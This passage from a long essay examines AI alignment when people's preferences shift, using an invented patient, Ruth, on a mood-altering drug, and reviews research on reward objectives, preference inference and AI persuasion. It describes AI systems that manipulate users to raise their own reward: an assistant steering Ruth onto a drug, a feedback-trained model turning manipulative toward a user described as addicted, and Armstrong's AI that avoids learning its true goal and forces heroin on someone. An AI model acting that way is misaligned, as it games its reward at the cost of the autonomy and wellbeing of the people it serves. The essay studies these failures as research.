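| Real-time reward | The person's at each step (θ_t) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it |
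| Final reward | The person's at the end (θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start (θ_0) | If later ratings don't count, the AI gains nothing by changing them |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | People should be able to change, but without the AI steering them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may use only policies that leave the ratings to develop as under inaction | Rule out influence first, then please the person |
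| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers pick (θ*) | Some judgements are better than others |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | No version of the person should lose from having the AI |

The UD in the last name stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes this test if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

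$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here *EU* is the expected total rating, π is the policy and π_noop is inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

### Twelve months with an assistant

Suppose that each month for 12 months, Ruth's assistant can recommend a drug or do nothing, and that she always takes its advice. Her ambitious life includes the choir, the campaign and dinner for twelve, and her quiet life is mostly walks and evenings at home. She rates a month of each as follows.

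| | Ambitious life | Quiet life |
|---|---|---|
| Unmedicated | 6 | 2 |
| Medicated | 3 | 8 |

The drug gives her the quiet life at once, but her ratings don't change until the second month. If she stops taking it, she returns to the ambitious life at once, and her old ratings return a month later. Without the drug, neither her life nor her ratings change. The drug has no other benefits, and its effect on her is much larger than any that researchers have found for SSRIs or GLP-1 drugs.

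This case is normatively ambiguous because the better choice depends on which of her ratings are used. By her unmedicated ratings, a year without the drug is worth 72 and a year on it 24. By her medicated ratings, those values are 36 and 96.

Under real-time reward, each month gets the rating Ruth would give it at the time. With the drug, she would rate one month 2 and eleven months 8, for a total of 90. Without it, she would rate all twelve months 6, for a total of 72, so the assistant recommends the drug.

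| Objective | Drug all year | Nothing | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 90 | 72 | Recommends the drug |
| Final | 96 | 72 | Recommends the drug |
| Initial | 24 | 72 | Nothing |
| Natural-shift | 24 | 72 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Not allowed | 72 | Nothing |
| Myopic (first month) | 2 | 6 | Nothing |
| Privileged, unmedicated ratings | 24 | 72 | Nothing |
| Privileged, medicated ratings | 96 | 36 | Recommends the drug |
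| ParetoUD | 24 by unmedicated ratings, 96 by medicated | 72 by unmedicated ratings, 36 by medicated | Nothing, because unmedicated Ruth would lose |

Nobody told the assistant to change Ruth, but under real-time reward it does, because eleven happy months outweigh one bad one. Final reward ignores her low rating of the first month, so it would favour the drug even if the assistant had only one month to plan for. By the end of that month, she would already be looking back with her new ratings (8 against 6).

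The real-time answer could be wrong about whether Ruth would be happier on the drug, because her medicated and unmedicated selves may not use the same scale. Pettigrew's weighted average has the same problem. If her medicated 8 is worth less than about 6.4 on the old scale, her total is lower with the drug than without it. If unmedicated Ruth knew how the assistant added up her ratings, she could also block the drug by rating its first month at −20 instead of 2. Medicated Ruth could then inflate her own ratings in return, and the two could keep escalating without limit.

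Doing nothing looks safer here only because the drug has no benefit that unmedicated Ruth recognises. The SSRI she actually took treated panic attacks. If she had rated the quiet life at 7 beforehand because it was free of panic, the year on the drug would be worth 84 to her unmedicated self and 96 to her medicated self. Both totals are higher than for doing nothing, so under ParetoUD the assistant would recommend the drug. Much ordinary prescribing is probably like this, but the test works only if someone knows how Ruth would rate the result, including side effects, under each set of preferences she might have.

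Initial reward has a less obvious flaw. It can give the AI a reason to change a person, because sometimes the person's original goal can't be reached any other way. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of a man who wants to be a poet. In their version, Derek would hate being a poet once he became one, but under initial reward the AI pushes him into it and keeps him there because he originally wanted it so much. Similarly, if a patient initially wanted above all to lose weight, an assistant might keep her on a drug that left her joyless, even after she had stopped caring about her weight.

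### Longer plans give more reason to influence

Over *H* months, the real-time total is 8*H* − 6 on the drug and 6*H* without it. If the assistant plans over one or two months, it does nothing. At three months the totals are equal, and from four months on it recommends the drug.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem along these lines for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, and the AI plans far enough ahead, then every policy that is best under real-time reward makes the change. This is because the loss from changing someone happens once and is eventually outweighed by a gain that recurs every month. Even if Ruth rated her first month on the drug at −200, an assistant that planned nine years ahead would still recommend it.

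Ruth can stop taking her drug, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover her case. The result is the same, because an assistant that serves the ratings she gives while taking it has no reason to suggest that she stop.

Making the AI short-sighted prevents this kind of influence but allows others. In the paper's example, a recommender system (software that picks what to show each user) can offer clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but makes people trust the site less later. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, which is one reason YouTube tried longer planning horizons. Similarly, a short-sighted assistant would recommend a medicine that felt wonderful for a week and then left people worse off, while an assistant that planned a year ahead wouldn't.

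### If Ruth is already taking the drug

Now suppose engineers install the assistant when Ruth is already on the drug. Her initial ratings are the medicated ones. Under initial reward, a year on the drug is worth 96 and a year off it is worth 36, so the assistant keeps her on it.

Suppose Ruth then loses her prescription for two months and her old ratings come back. She now rates the quiet life at 2 and wants to rejoin the choir, but the assistant still judges everything by the ratings it started with, so it urges her to take the drug again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring her ratings again periodically may not help, because engineers who do so while she is on the drug will get the same numbers. Under initial reward, the assistant favors whichever preferences Ruth had when it was installed, which were her unmedicated ones in the first case and are her medicated ones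 here.

The cautious objectives have a related problem, because someone has to define doing nothing. If her pharmacy renews the prescription automatically, inaction keeps her on the drug, and so would an assistant following natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD. If the prescription lapses unless the assistant reminds her, she comes off the drug under all three, though natural-shift reward gives her one last month. Her values and the drug are the same in both cases, so how she lives would depend on the pharmacy's renewal settings. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice and advise extra caution where it is.

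### The numbers can't tell treatment from manipulation

The same numbers can describe a different case. Sam gambles most nights. Untreated, he rates a month of gambling at 6 and a month of quiet evenings at 2. On a drug that reduces the urge to gamble, he rates the gambling at 3 and the quiet evenings at 8. The drug stops the gambling at once, but his ratings change a month later.

Most people would now want the assistant to recommend the drug. It does so under real-time and final reward, for the same reason that seemed sinister in Ruth's case. Under the five objectives that had it leave Ruth alone, it also leaves Sam to gamble. In a third story, the drug causes the gambling. If the life rated 6 and then 3 is Marc Mancini's before he took pramipexole, and the life rated 2 and then 8 is his gambling, then real-time reward favours the drug, even though it led him to lose his house.

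An AI that sees only the numbers must give the same advice in all three cases, so if its advice is right for Sam, it is wrong for Mancini. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument by comparing Bob with Diana, who is on her sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, but many people think the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each case, a general formula may be unable to find it from the ratings alone.

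One natural objection is that the model leaves out too much, such as the money Sam's gambling costs and the harm it does to his family. Including these effects helps with Sam and Mancini, because an observer can see debts without asking either man how he feels. It helps less with Ruth. If she drops the campaign and takes up walking, there may be no damage to record, and whether she has lost something depends on whose ratings we use. Calling Sam's urge a compulsion and Ruth's enthusiasm a value favors one set of ratings, and someone has to justify that choice from outside the model.

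### What current training resembles

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually maximize total clicks or other engagement, measured as it happens. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this objective to real-time reward, which creates similar incentives.

Chatbots trained on human feedback are closer to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters or misleads its reader has already done so by the time she rates it. The paper also lists this training under myopic reward, since it usually scores one answer at a time. A third method, which resembles initial reward, is to learn someone's ratings once and then train an AI on them over long conversations. A therapy chatbot built this way might encourage the unhealthy thinking a patient started with, even if he would otherwise have come to question it. All these comparisons simplify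 how the training works.

Some evidence suggests that such incentives affect real models. In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described further training a safety-trained model to win a thumbs-up from users. The model very rarely became manipulative, but it did in his example, where the user's stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

An experiment on conspiracy theories comes close to Bob's case. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People whose chatbot had argued for the conspiracy rated it more informative and trusted AI more than those whose chatbot had argued against it. A company that trained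 on such ratings alone would reward the chatbot that promoted conspiracies. But telling the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened the increase in belief, later corrections reversed it, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

### AIs that steer what they learn

Researchers noticed a version of this problem years before DR-MDPs. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an AI that learns its values while it works. If it can predict how a question will change its values, it may have a reason not to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) also studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

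The 2015 paper gives a deliberately silly example in which an AI thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can either bake one cake or kill three people. It could ask its programmers which purpose is right, and it already knows they would say cake. It doesn't ask, because it would then bake one cake and score only 1. If it stays uncertain, it can kill three people and expect to score 1.5, since it gives killing a 50% chance of being its purpose and scoring 3.

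The obvious mistake is that the AI knows what it would learn but hasn't changed its mind. Armstrong proposes a condition to rule this out, which he calls conservation of expected ethics:

$$E\big(P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big) = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

*C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct set of values, *h* is any fact, and *a* is any action. The AI may expect to learn something, but no action can shift its confidence in a predictable direction. An AI that knew the answer would be "cake" would already believe it. Armstrong admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

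His other proposal is to compensate the AI for any change in its goals. When it switches from values *u* to values *v*, its score becomes

$$v - E(v \mid u \to v) + E(u \mid u \to u)$$

The second term subtracts what the AI expects to gain under the new values, and the third adds what it would have expected if the switch had failed. In Ruth's case, the assistant would lose the 88 points from her eleven happy months and get the 66 she would have given to eleven ambitious months. With the 2 points from the first month, the drug scores 68 and doing nothing scores 72, so the assistant no longer has a reason to recommend the drug.

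That removes the incentive, but the assistant is only indifferent. If a doctor puts Ruth on the drug, the assistant doesn't object, and it then tries to satisfy the ratings she gives while on it. Armstrong wants an AI to accept only the changes its designers have approved and to resist illegitimate ones, so the designers still have to say which changes are legitimate.

Another of Armstrong's examples, about heroin, shows that an AI can go wrong even if it regards a person's preferences as a fixed fact. The AI can force heroin on someone or leave him alone. At first it is at least 90% sure that he prefers to avoid heroin, so it leaves him alone. Then it learns that people who have been forced to take heroin desperately seek more, while people who haven't mildly avoid it. Because the AI assumes that people act rationally on their preferences, it concludes that he strongly wants heroin if he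 has been forced to take it and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise, which is the only preference that fits both facts. Forcing heroin on him now scores 2 and leaving him alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on him.

The AI has become worse at helping him, even though it now predicts his behaviour better. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because a complicated enough preference can explain any behaviour.

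One objection is that his desperate seeking doesn't show that heroin is good for him, since it could equally show that being without it has become terrible. The AI can't infer from his behaviour alone how his life on heroin compares with his life before. That is a fair criticism of the scores of 2 and 1, but it means that the AI's choice depends on assumptions nobody has checked, which is worrying if it is recommending medicines.

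### How far AI can change minds, and prescriptions

How much any of this matters depends on how strongly AI can influence people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI argued more persuasively than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. It was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

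Covert influence over a longer period seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

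Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has carried over to the real world. Both points are reassuring about the slow, hidden steering that an assistant could do while managing Ruth's calendar.

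It is less reassuring about medicines, because patients often raise the subject themselves. If Ruth asks whether she should start a GLP-1 drug, she has started the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive. But changing someone's opinion of an economic policy is different from getting them to inject themselves every week, and a prescription drug normally also requires a doctor's agreement.

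Drug advertisements can change what chatbots recommend. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the share went from 0% to 100%. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time.

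The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of bad treatments. The models often switched from one medically appropriate drug to another, so a doctor checking the answer might see nothing wrong. But two appropriate drugs can affect a person's emotions or motivation differently, as an SSRI and bupropion might, and an advertisement could determine which effects a patient gets. The researchers did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions or patients' decisions, so there is little direct evidence on how much chatbots influence which medicines people take.

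## Can an AI tell a change of values from a symptom, a side effect or noise?

When Ruth stops going to tenants' meetings, her values may have changed, or she may be ill again, have lost motivation because of her medicine, or just have had a tiring month. All eight objectives in the DR-MDP analysis require her ratings as input. An assistant has to infer those ratings, mostly from what she does, and all four explanations can lead to the same behavior.

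### Caring less or acting less firmly

As with Ruth's choir attendance earlier, only the product of β and the rewards *R* affects choices, so doubling every reward and halving β changes nothing:

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \times 2R = \beta R$$

A drug that halves the product may have made Ruth care half as much, or act half as firmly on what she cares about, and more observations of the same kind can't show which. The difference still matters to her, because she might be grateful for a reminder about the meeting if she cares as much as ever, but would be nagged by it if she cares less.

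A change of values is hardest to tell from a symptom, a side effect or noise when all of a person's preferences weaken together. Suppose Ruth used to choose choir over staying on the sofa on 88% of evenings, and a tenants' meeting over the sofa on 73%.

| | Before | Everything halves | Only choir halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir over the sofa | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Tenants' meeting over the sofa | 73% | 62% | 73% |

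In the last column, choir has fallen relative to the campaign, and a change in β can't explain that unless her choices became noisier for choir alone. A change in either β or her values could explain the middle column. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, prove a similar result for two-player games. Under certain conditions, behaviour reveals the relative weights of a player's concerns but not their overall scale, which has to be assumed. An AI could therefore notice the loss of one interest more easily than emotional blunting, which weakens many at once.

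The escitalopram experiment has the same ambiguity. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts*, a study of the same kind of reversal task, treats "reinforcement sensitivity" as one way to describe randomness in choices, although the term suggests a measure of how much rewards matter to someone. Robinson and Chase's review of research on anhedonia, *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, calls value and noise "two sides of the same coin". They add that someone who finds neither option interesting will choose more or less at random, so a model may record her loss of interest as noise. They also think it plausible that anhedonia makes choices noisier. If so, a symptom of depression and a side effect of its treatment could shift reinforcement sensitivity in the same direction.

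Robinson and Chase suggest testing people on several unrelated tasks, since someone whose choices are generally noisy should be noisy on all of them. An effect on only one task could therefore rule out general noise, but the test might not distinguish general noise from general blunting.

Extra assumptions can solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if we know β, how much someone discounts the future and what her actions lead to, her behaviour determines her rewards up to a known set of transformations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing two agents with the same rewards in different conditions can narrow those rewards down further. We could treat Ruth at 38 and Ruth at 48 as the two agents, but we would have to assume that she still wants the same things, which is what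 we were trying to find out.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

So far, Ruth has been roughly rational, apart from some noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result:

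$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Even an AI that could predict everything Ruth would ever do couldn't work out what she wants from her behaviour alone.

| What Ruth wants | How she decides | What skipping choir would mean |
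|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | Her values changed |
| Nothing | By reflex | Nothing |
| The opposite of what she does | She always picks the worst option | She now wants to go |
| To sing, as before | Well, except where the drug saps her motivation | A side effect |

Scientists usually handle such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that the explanations in the first three rows are among the simplest. The fourth is probably longer, because it has to specify which of Ruth's actions are mistakes, but they argue for this without proving it. All of these results depend on using a reasonable programming language. Simplicity clearly can't rule out the reversed Ruth of the third row, though, because adding two minus signs is enough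 to turn a sensible explanation into its opposite.

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observation alone. For medicines, one such assumption might be that someone who has cared about something for twenty years usually still cares, even if they suddenly do much less about it. Another might be that people who say they miss something usually do. An AI using these assumptions would judge many cases sensibly, but the first would lead it to mistake a sincere change of heart for a side effect.

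A programmer could instead give the AI a list of known human biases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a list may omit important ones. It could easily leave out the effects of a particular dose of escitalopram.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply their framework to an AI that changes someone's behaviour, for example by injecting her with a drug. She may now be rationally pursuing new goals, or she may have the same goals and be forced by the drug to act against them. Both descriptions fit everything she does. The framework can represent the difference between a new value and an overridden one, but someone has to supply the belief that decides between them.

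### The same kidney patients, again and again

People's answers also change without any known cause. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

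The researchers invited people to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,410 who took part, the analysis covers only the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. But even a 20% rate can occur without anyone changing their mind. If β times the difference in reward stays at 1.4, the choice rule predicts the less usual answer 20% of the time in every session.

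The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely their models matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Steady preferences with a constant amount of noise wouldn't produce that decline, so either some people's way of deciding or their attention changed.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by how consistent their answers and their fitted models were. The 147 who were consistent on both measures relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 who were inconsistent on both kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. The choices don't show why people changed. Those who came to rely more on one feature may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they think, and an AI should probably follow the change only in the second case.

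This instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the inconsistent group than for the consistent one. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. Its gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors in every group. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that a person gives differently each time. For the inconsistent group, errors also increased with time since training, by a statistically significant amount for three of the four sessions used as training data.

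The study didn't ask participants about medicines. If they resembled US adults overall, about 65 of the 404 were taking an antidepressant, and any effect it had on their choices can't be separated from other influences. Two weeks of imaginary decisions also can't show a change like Ruth's, which took ten years. But the study shows that choices reveal little about what caused them, even when attentive people answer the same questions up to ten times.

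### One rater in eight

Companies train chatbots on ratings from many people, which dilutes the effect of any one medicine. Suppose that 12% of raters take a GLP-1 drug, the same share as among US adults in KFF's *1 in 8 Adults Say They Are Currently Taking a GLP-1 Drug* (2025), and that it lowers their rating of something, such as advice to host big dinners, by half a standard deviation. No study has found such an effect, so the half is invented. The average rating then falls by

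$$0.12 \times 0.5 = 0.06$$

standard deviations. If half of all raters used to score the advice above some cut-off, and the ratings are bell-shaped, about 48% would still do so. To have an 80% chance of noticing the fall, a company would need to compare about 4,400 raters from before the drug became popular with 4,400 from after.

Several medicines together could have a larger effect. If the 19.3% of adults who take medication for their mental health (NCHS) also rated the dinners half a standard deviation lower, and the effects added up in people who take both medicines, the average rating would fall by about 0.16 standard deviations. A small shift matters mainly when two answers are nearly tied, because it could then change which one training rewards.

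An assistant personalised to one person on the drug, such as Ruth, would receive ratings that reflect the whole shift of 0.5. Her chance of rating the advice above the cut-off would fall to 31% if it was 50% before the drug. If her ratings vary from day to day as much as ratings vary between people, about 63 ratings from before the drug and 63 from after would give the same 80% chance of detecting the change. So the assistant could fairly easily discover that Ruth has changed, but it couldn't tell why from the ratings alone.

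### What other evidence could add

Evidence beyond choices would help, because the possible causes tend to leave different traces.

| Cause | When the change begins | If she stops the drug | What she is likely to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values, unrelated to the drug | At any time | It stays | It matters less, and here is why |
| A symptom | Often before treatment or in a relapse | It stays or gets worse | She misses it |
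| A side effect | After a new drug or a higher dose | It usually fades | She misses it, or shrugs |
| Noise | No pattern | No pattern | Nothing in particular |

A drug that really changed someone's values would not fit any row. The change would start when she took the drug and might fade as it wore off, but while the change lasted she would defend it with reasons.

**Dated treatment records** show whether a change followed a new prescription. Suppose that among 1,000 people who start a drug, 20 lose an interest within a year because of it and 100 lose one for other reasons. An AI that blamed the drug every time would be right in 17% of cases. If all 20 drug-related losses began in the first three months and the other 100 were spread evenly over the year, an AI that blamed the drug only for losses in those three months would catch all 20, along with 25 of the others, and be right 44% of the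 time. Its accuracy could be lower in practice, because people often start medicines at difficult times, when they may be dropping interests anyway. Records can also be incomplete. KFF found that 17% of people who had taken a GLP-1 drug got it from an online provider or website and 9% from a medical spa or aesthetic centre, so their own doctors may not know about it.

**Repeated questions** can show people's values better than their choices do. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) reviews 11 ways to detect when the same answer has come to mean something different. In one, people name the five areas of life that matter most to them and divide 100 points between them. In another, they rate the same imaginary person's situation on different dates. If Ruth read the same description every year of a woman who sings on Thursdays and cooks for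 her friends, and rated that life lower each time, her standard must have changed.

Sébille and colleagues conclude that no method is best, and all of them allow other explanations. For example, if Ruth is asked now how much choir mattered to her at 38, her answer depends on her memory. The shifts are also usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found that 130 of 150 studies detected at least one, but only 16.3% of the individual tests did. Treatment needn't be the cause, either. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* describes a trial of talking therapy in which low mood came to count for less in how patients' answers measured depression, and the same thing happened to a lesser degree in the control group.

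A modest change in one person's score on a repeated laboratory task could easily be measurement error. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, and found that estimates of their sensitivity to reward and punishment were only fairly reliable.

**Relatives** may notice what the patient doesn't, but they can miss private behaviour, as some caregivers did with hypersexuality in Parkinson's disease. Outside observers' standards can also shift. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, a study of adolescents, found that the way items fitted together changed over the first weeks in both the clinicians' ratings and the patients' own. A relative may also have a motive for blaming the medicine. If Ruth started standing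 up to her brother, he might prefer to think that the pills were the cause.

**Behaviour after stopping** a medicine is some of the best evidence of whether it caused a change, particularly if a lost interest returns and then fades again when treatment restarts. But withdrawal, relapse and the reason for stopping can all distort this evidence. In KFF's poll, 14% of people who had ever taken a GLP-1 drug had stopped because of the cost and 13% because of side effects. An assistant should never encourage someone to skip doses to learn more about them.

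**Asking the person** is the easiest method and the only one that gives her reasons, but people describe their own priorities imperfectly. Keswani and colleagues asked those who completed all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and their choices was largest among people who answered most consistently, probably because they used only a few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was borderline significant and didn't appear when people ranked the features instead.

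### Privacy and being believed

To use all this evidence, an assistant would need Ruth's prescriptions and doses, regular reports on her mood and perhaps her mother's opinion of her. If the wrong people got this information, it could harm her at work or in a custody dispute. For a company training a chatbot on thousands of raters, correcting a shift of perhaps 0.06 probably doesn't justify collecting their medical histories. Ruth would benefit more from her own assistant knowing what she takes, but it could wait to ask until a change seems important, and let her decline to answer.

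An assistant that knows what she takes might stop believing her. NCHS found that 24.9% of women and 13.4% of men took medication for their mental health in 2024, so a system that gave less weight to people on such drugs would discount women almost twice as often as men. It would also often be wrong about the cause, as the example of the 1,000 patients shows. If patients learned that a prescription made their assistant take them less seriously, some might hide the prescription or avoid treatment.

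Even when a drug did cause a change, the person may be right to welcome it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates finding out what people want from deciding what an AI should serve. Better medical data helps only with the first. If an SSRI gave Ruth the nerve to leave a bad job, that wouldn't be a reason for the assistant to hide her resignation letter.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. They admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. An assistant can respect Ruth's self-determination by treating her answer as an instruction, even when it is weak evidence about what caused the change. If she says to drop the tenants' meetings, the assistant can mention that she started missing them soon after her dose went up, and then drop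 them.

Marc Mancini is a harder case because, while he was taking pramipexole and gambling, he would probably have told an AI assistant that he was having fun. The assistant would have had good reason to question him, but the best reason was the money leaving his account, which would have been just as good a reason without the drug.

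## What could an AI be aligned to instead?

Even if Ruth's assistant knew which changes her medicines had caused, it would still have to decide which of her preferences to serve, the earlier ones or the current ones. Researchers have proposed several targets besides a person's current preferences, and two cases help to compare them. First, suppose Ruth no longer cares about choir or the tenants' campaign because her SSRI has blunted her emotions. Second, suppose Omar takes semaglutide to lose weight and now rarely wants a third beer. Like the volunteers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, he hadn't been trying to drink less. Neither Ruth nor Omar minds the change.

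Many people would want an assistant to ask Ruth about the choir and to leave Omar alone. A good proposal should either lead to that result or explain why the result is wrong.

### Fixing values at one date, or averaging them

An engineer could fix the target at someone's values on a certain date, as the initial-reward objective does. If the date were Ruth's 38th birthday, her assistant would keep reminding her of tenants' meetings however the SSRI changed her. But she was having panic attacks at 38, so it would also keep helping her avoid whatever frightened her then. Omar's assistant would go on ordering his old amount of beer. This problem, called lock-in, arises whichever date the engineer chooses.

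Averaging over time is gentler. Each month, the assistant could move its picture of her values, *M*, a fraction λ of the way towards her present values, *V*:

$$M \leftarrow (1-\lambda)M + \lambda V$$

With λ at 0.1, Ruth's old values keep about half their weight after seven months and 8% after two years. Omar's beer order would soon adjust, but Ruth's assistant would give the choir almost as little weight as she does now. An equal average over her whole life would preserve her old values for longer, but it would also give some weight to what she wanted at 12.

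Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, used this updating rule to study a society in which everyone has a personal AI. They simulated 1,000 people, each with values along 60 dimensions, of which 40 apply to the whole society and 20 to local groups. At every step, people explore at random, move towards their neighbours' values, and adapt to *E*, the values that currently work best in their environment. The AI also pulls them back towards its picture of them. Leaving out exploration and neighbours, the rule is

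$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V)$$

Here *w* is how fast people adapt. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it works as a measure of the AI's influence over its user. If *E* moves at a steady speed, their equations imply that people end up behind it by a delay of

$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With the default settings (*w* at 0.05, α and λ at 0.1), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the AI had no influence. Raising α to 0.4 increases the delay to 100 steps, but if the AI also learned four times as fast, the delay would fall back to 40.

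Sudden changes caused more trouble. After an extreme shift in *E*, simulated people under weak AI influence recovered quickly, while those under strong influence stayed badly adapted. They also kept using their AIs, because people in the model trust an AI that matches their values, even when both are out of date. If institutions follow people's values too, people's slow adaptation also slows the change in norms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the AI's influence whenever its user falls behind.

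The result depends heavily on the definition of *E*. Since *E* is defined as the best set of values, anything that delays people in reaching it does harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some real shifts are bad, such as an erosion of human rights, and that their model can't distinguish these from good ones.

The model doesn't include medicines, but we can add one as a constant push *p* on *V*. If *E* stays constant, the person's values settle at *E* + *p*/*w*, whatever α is, because the AI's picture of her values eventually catches up with them. An assistant like this would slow the SSRI's effect on Ruth and Omar's loss of interest in beer, but wouldn't prevent either.

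### What Ruth would want if she knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a target that doesn't depend on what people want at a particular time. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should work out what people would want under better conditions. LessWrong's short reference entry of the same name describes an AI predicting what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we hope to be. The AI would do this for all of humanity and look for desires that converge. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for a very powerful AI acting for everyone, but the idea also applies to one person.

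Aligning an AI to what people would want if they were better informed deals fairly well with side effects that nobody mentioned. A better-informed Ruth would know that SSRIs can numb people, and would remember what singing used to be like. If she would then try a lower dose, the assistant has a reason to bring it up. A better-informed Omar would probably be pleased to be drinking less.

But someone has to choose the state of mind in which Ruth's imagined reflection starts. If she is still numb, she could learn every fact about evictions and remain unmoved, but she may be reasoning in a panic if the AI imagines her without the drug. Her own wishes about what kind of person to be don't settle the choice either, since at 38 she wished above all to be calmer, and at 48 she may have no particular wish to be different.

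Where Ruth's reflection leads also depends on the path it takes. One friend might send her to a philosophy class and another to church, each expecting her to come back wiser. An AI that simulates her thinking has to choose what she reads, whom she talks to and in what order, and it could make those choices to reach a conclusion it already favours. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people in the way they would wish, but the AI would then have to extrapolate that wish too.

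Requiring that desires converge gives some protection. If Ruth went back to the campaign after nine out of ten different courses of reflection, the assistant would have a fair reason to mention it. If she did so after only five, it should keep quiet. Nobody knows how to run such a test on a real person, and in predictions about a whole society, small errors would soon grow large.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept aligning AI with better-informed preferences as a partial solution. This works when someone has learned something, but a person whose values have drifted isn't better informed than before. If the SSRI changed what Ruth cares about without teaching her anything, more information may not show which of her outlooks to prefer.

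### How the change came about

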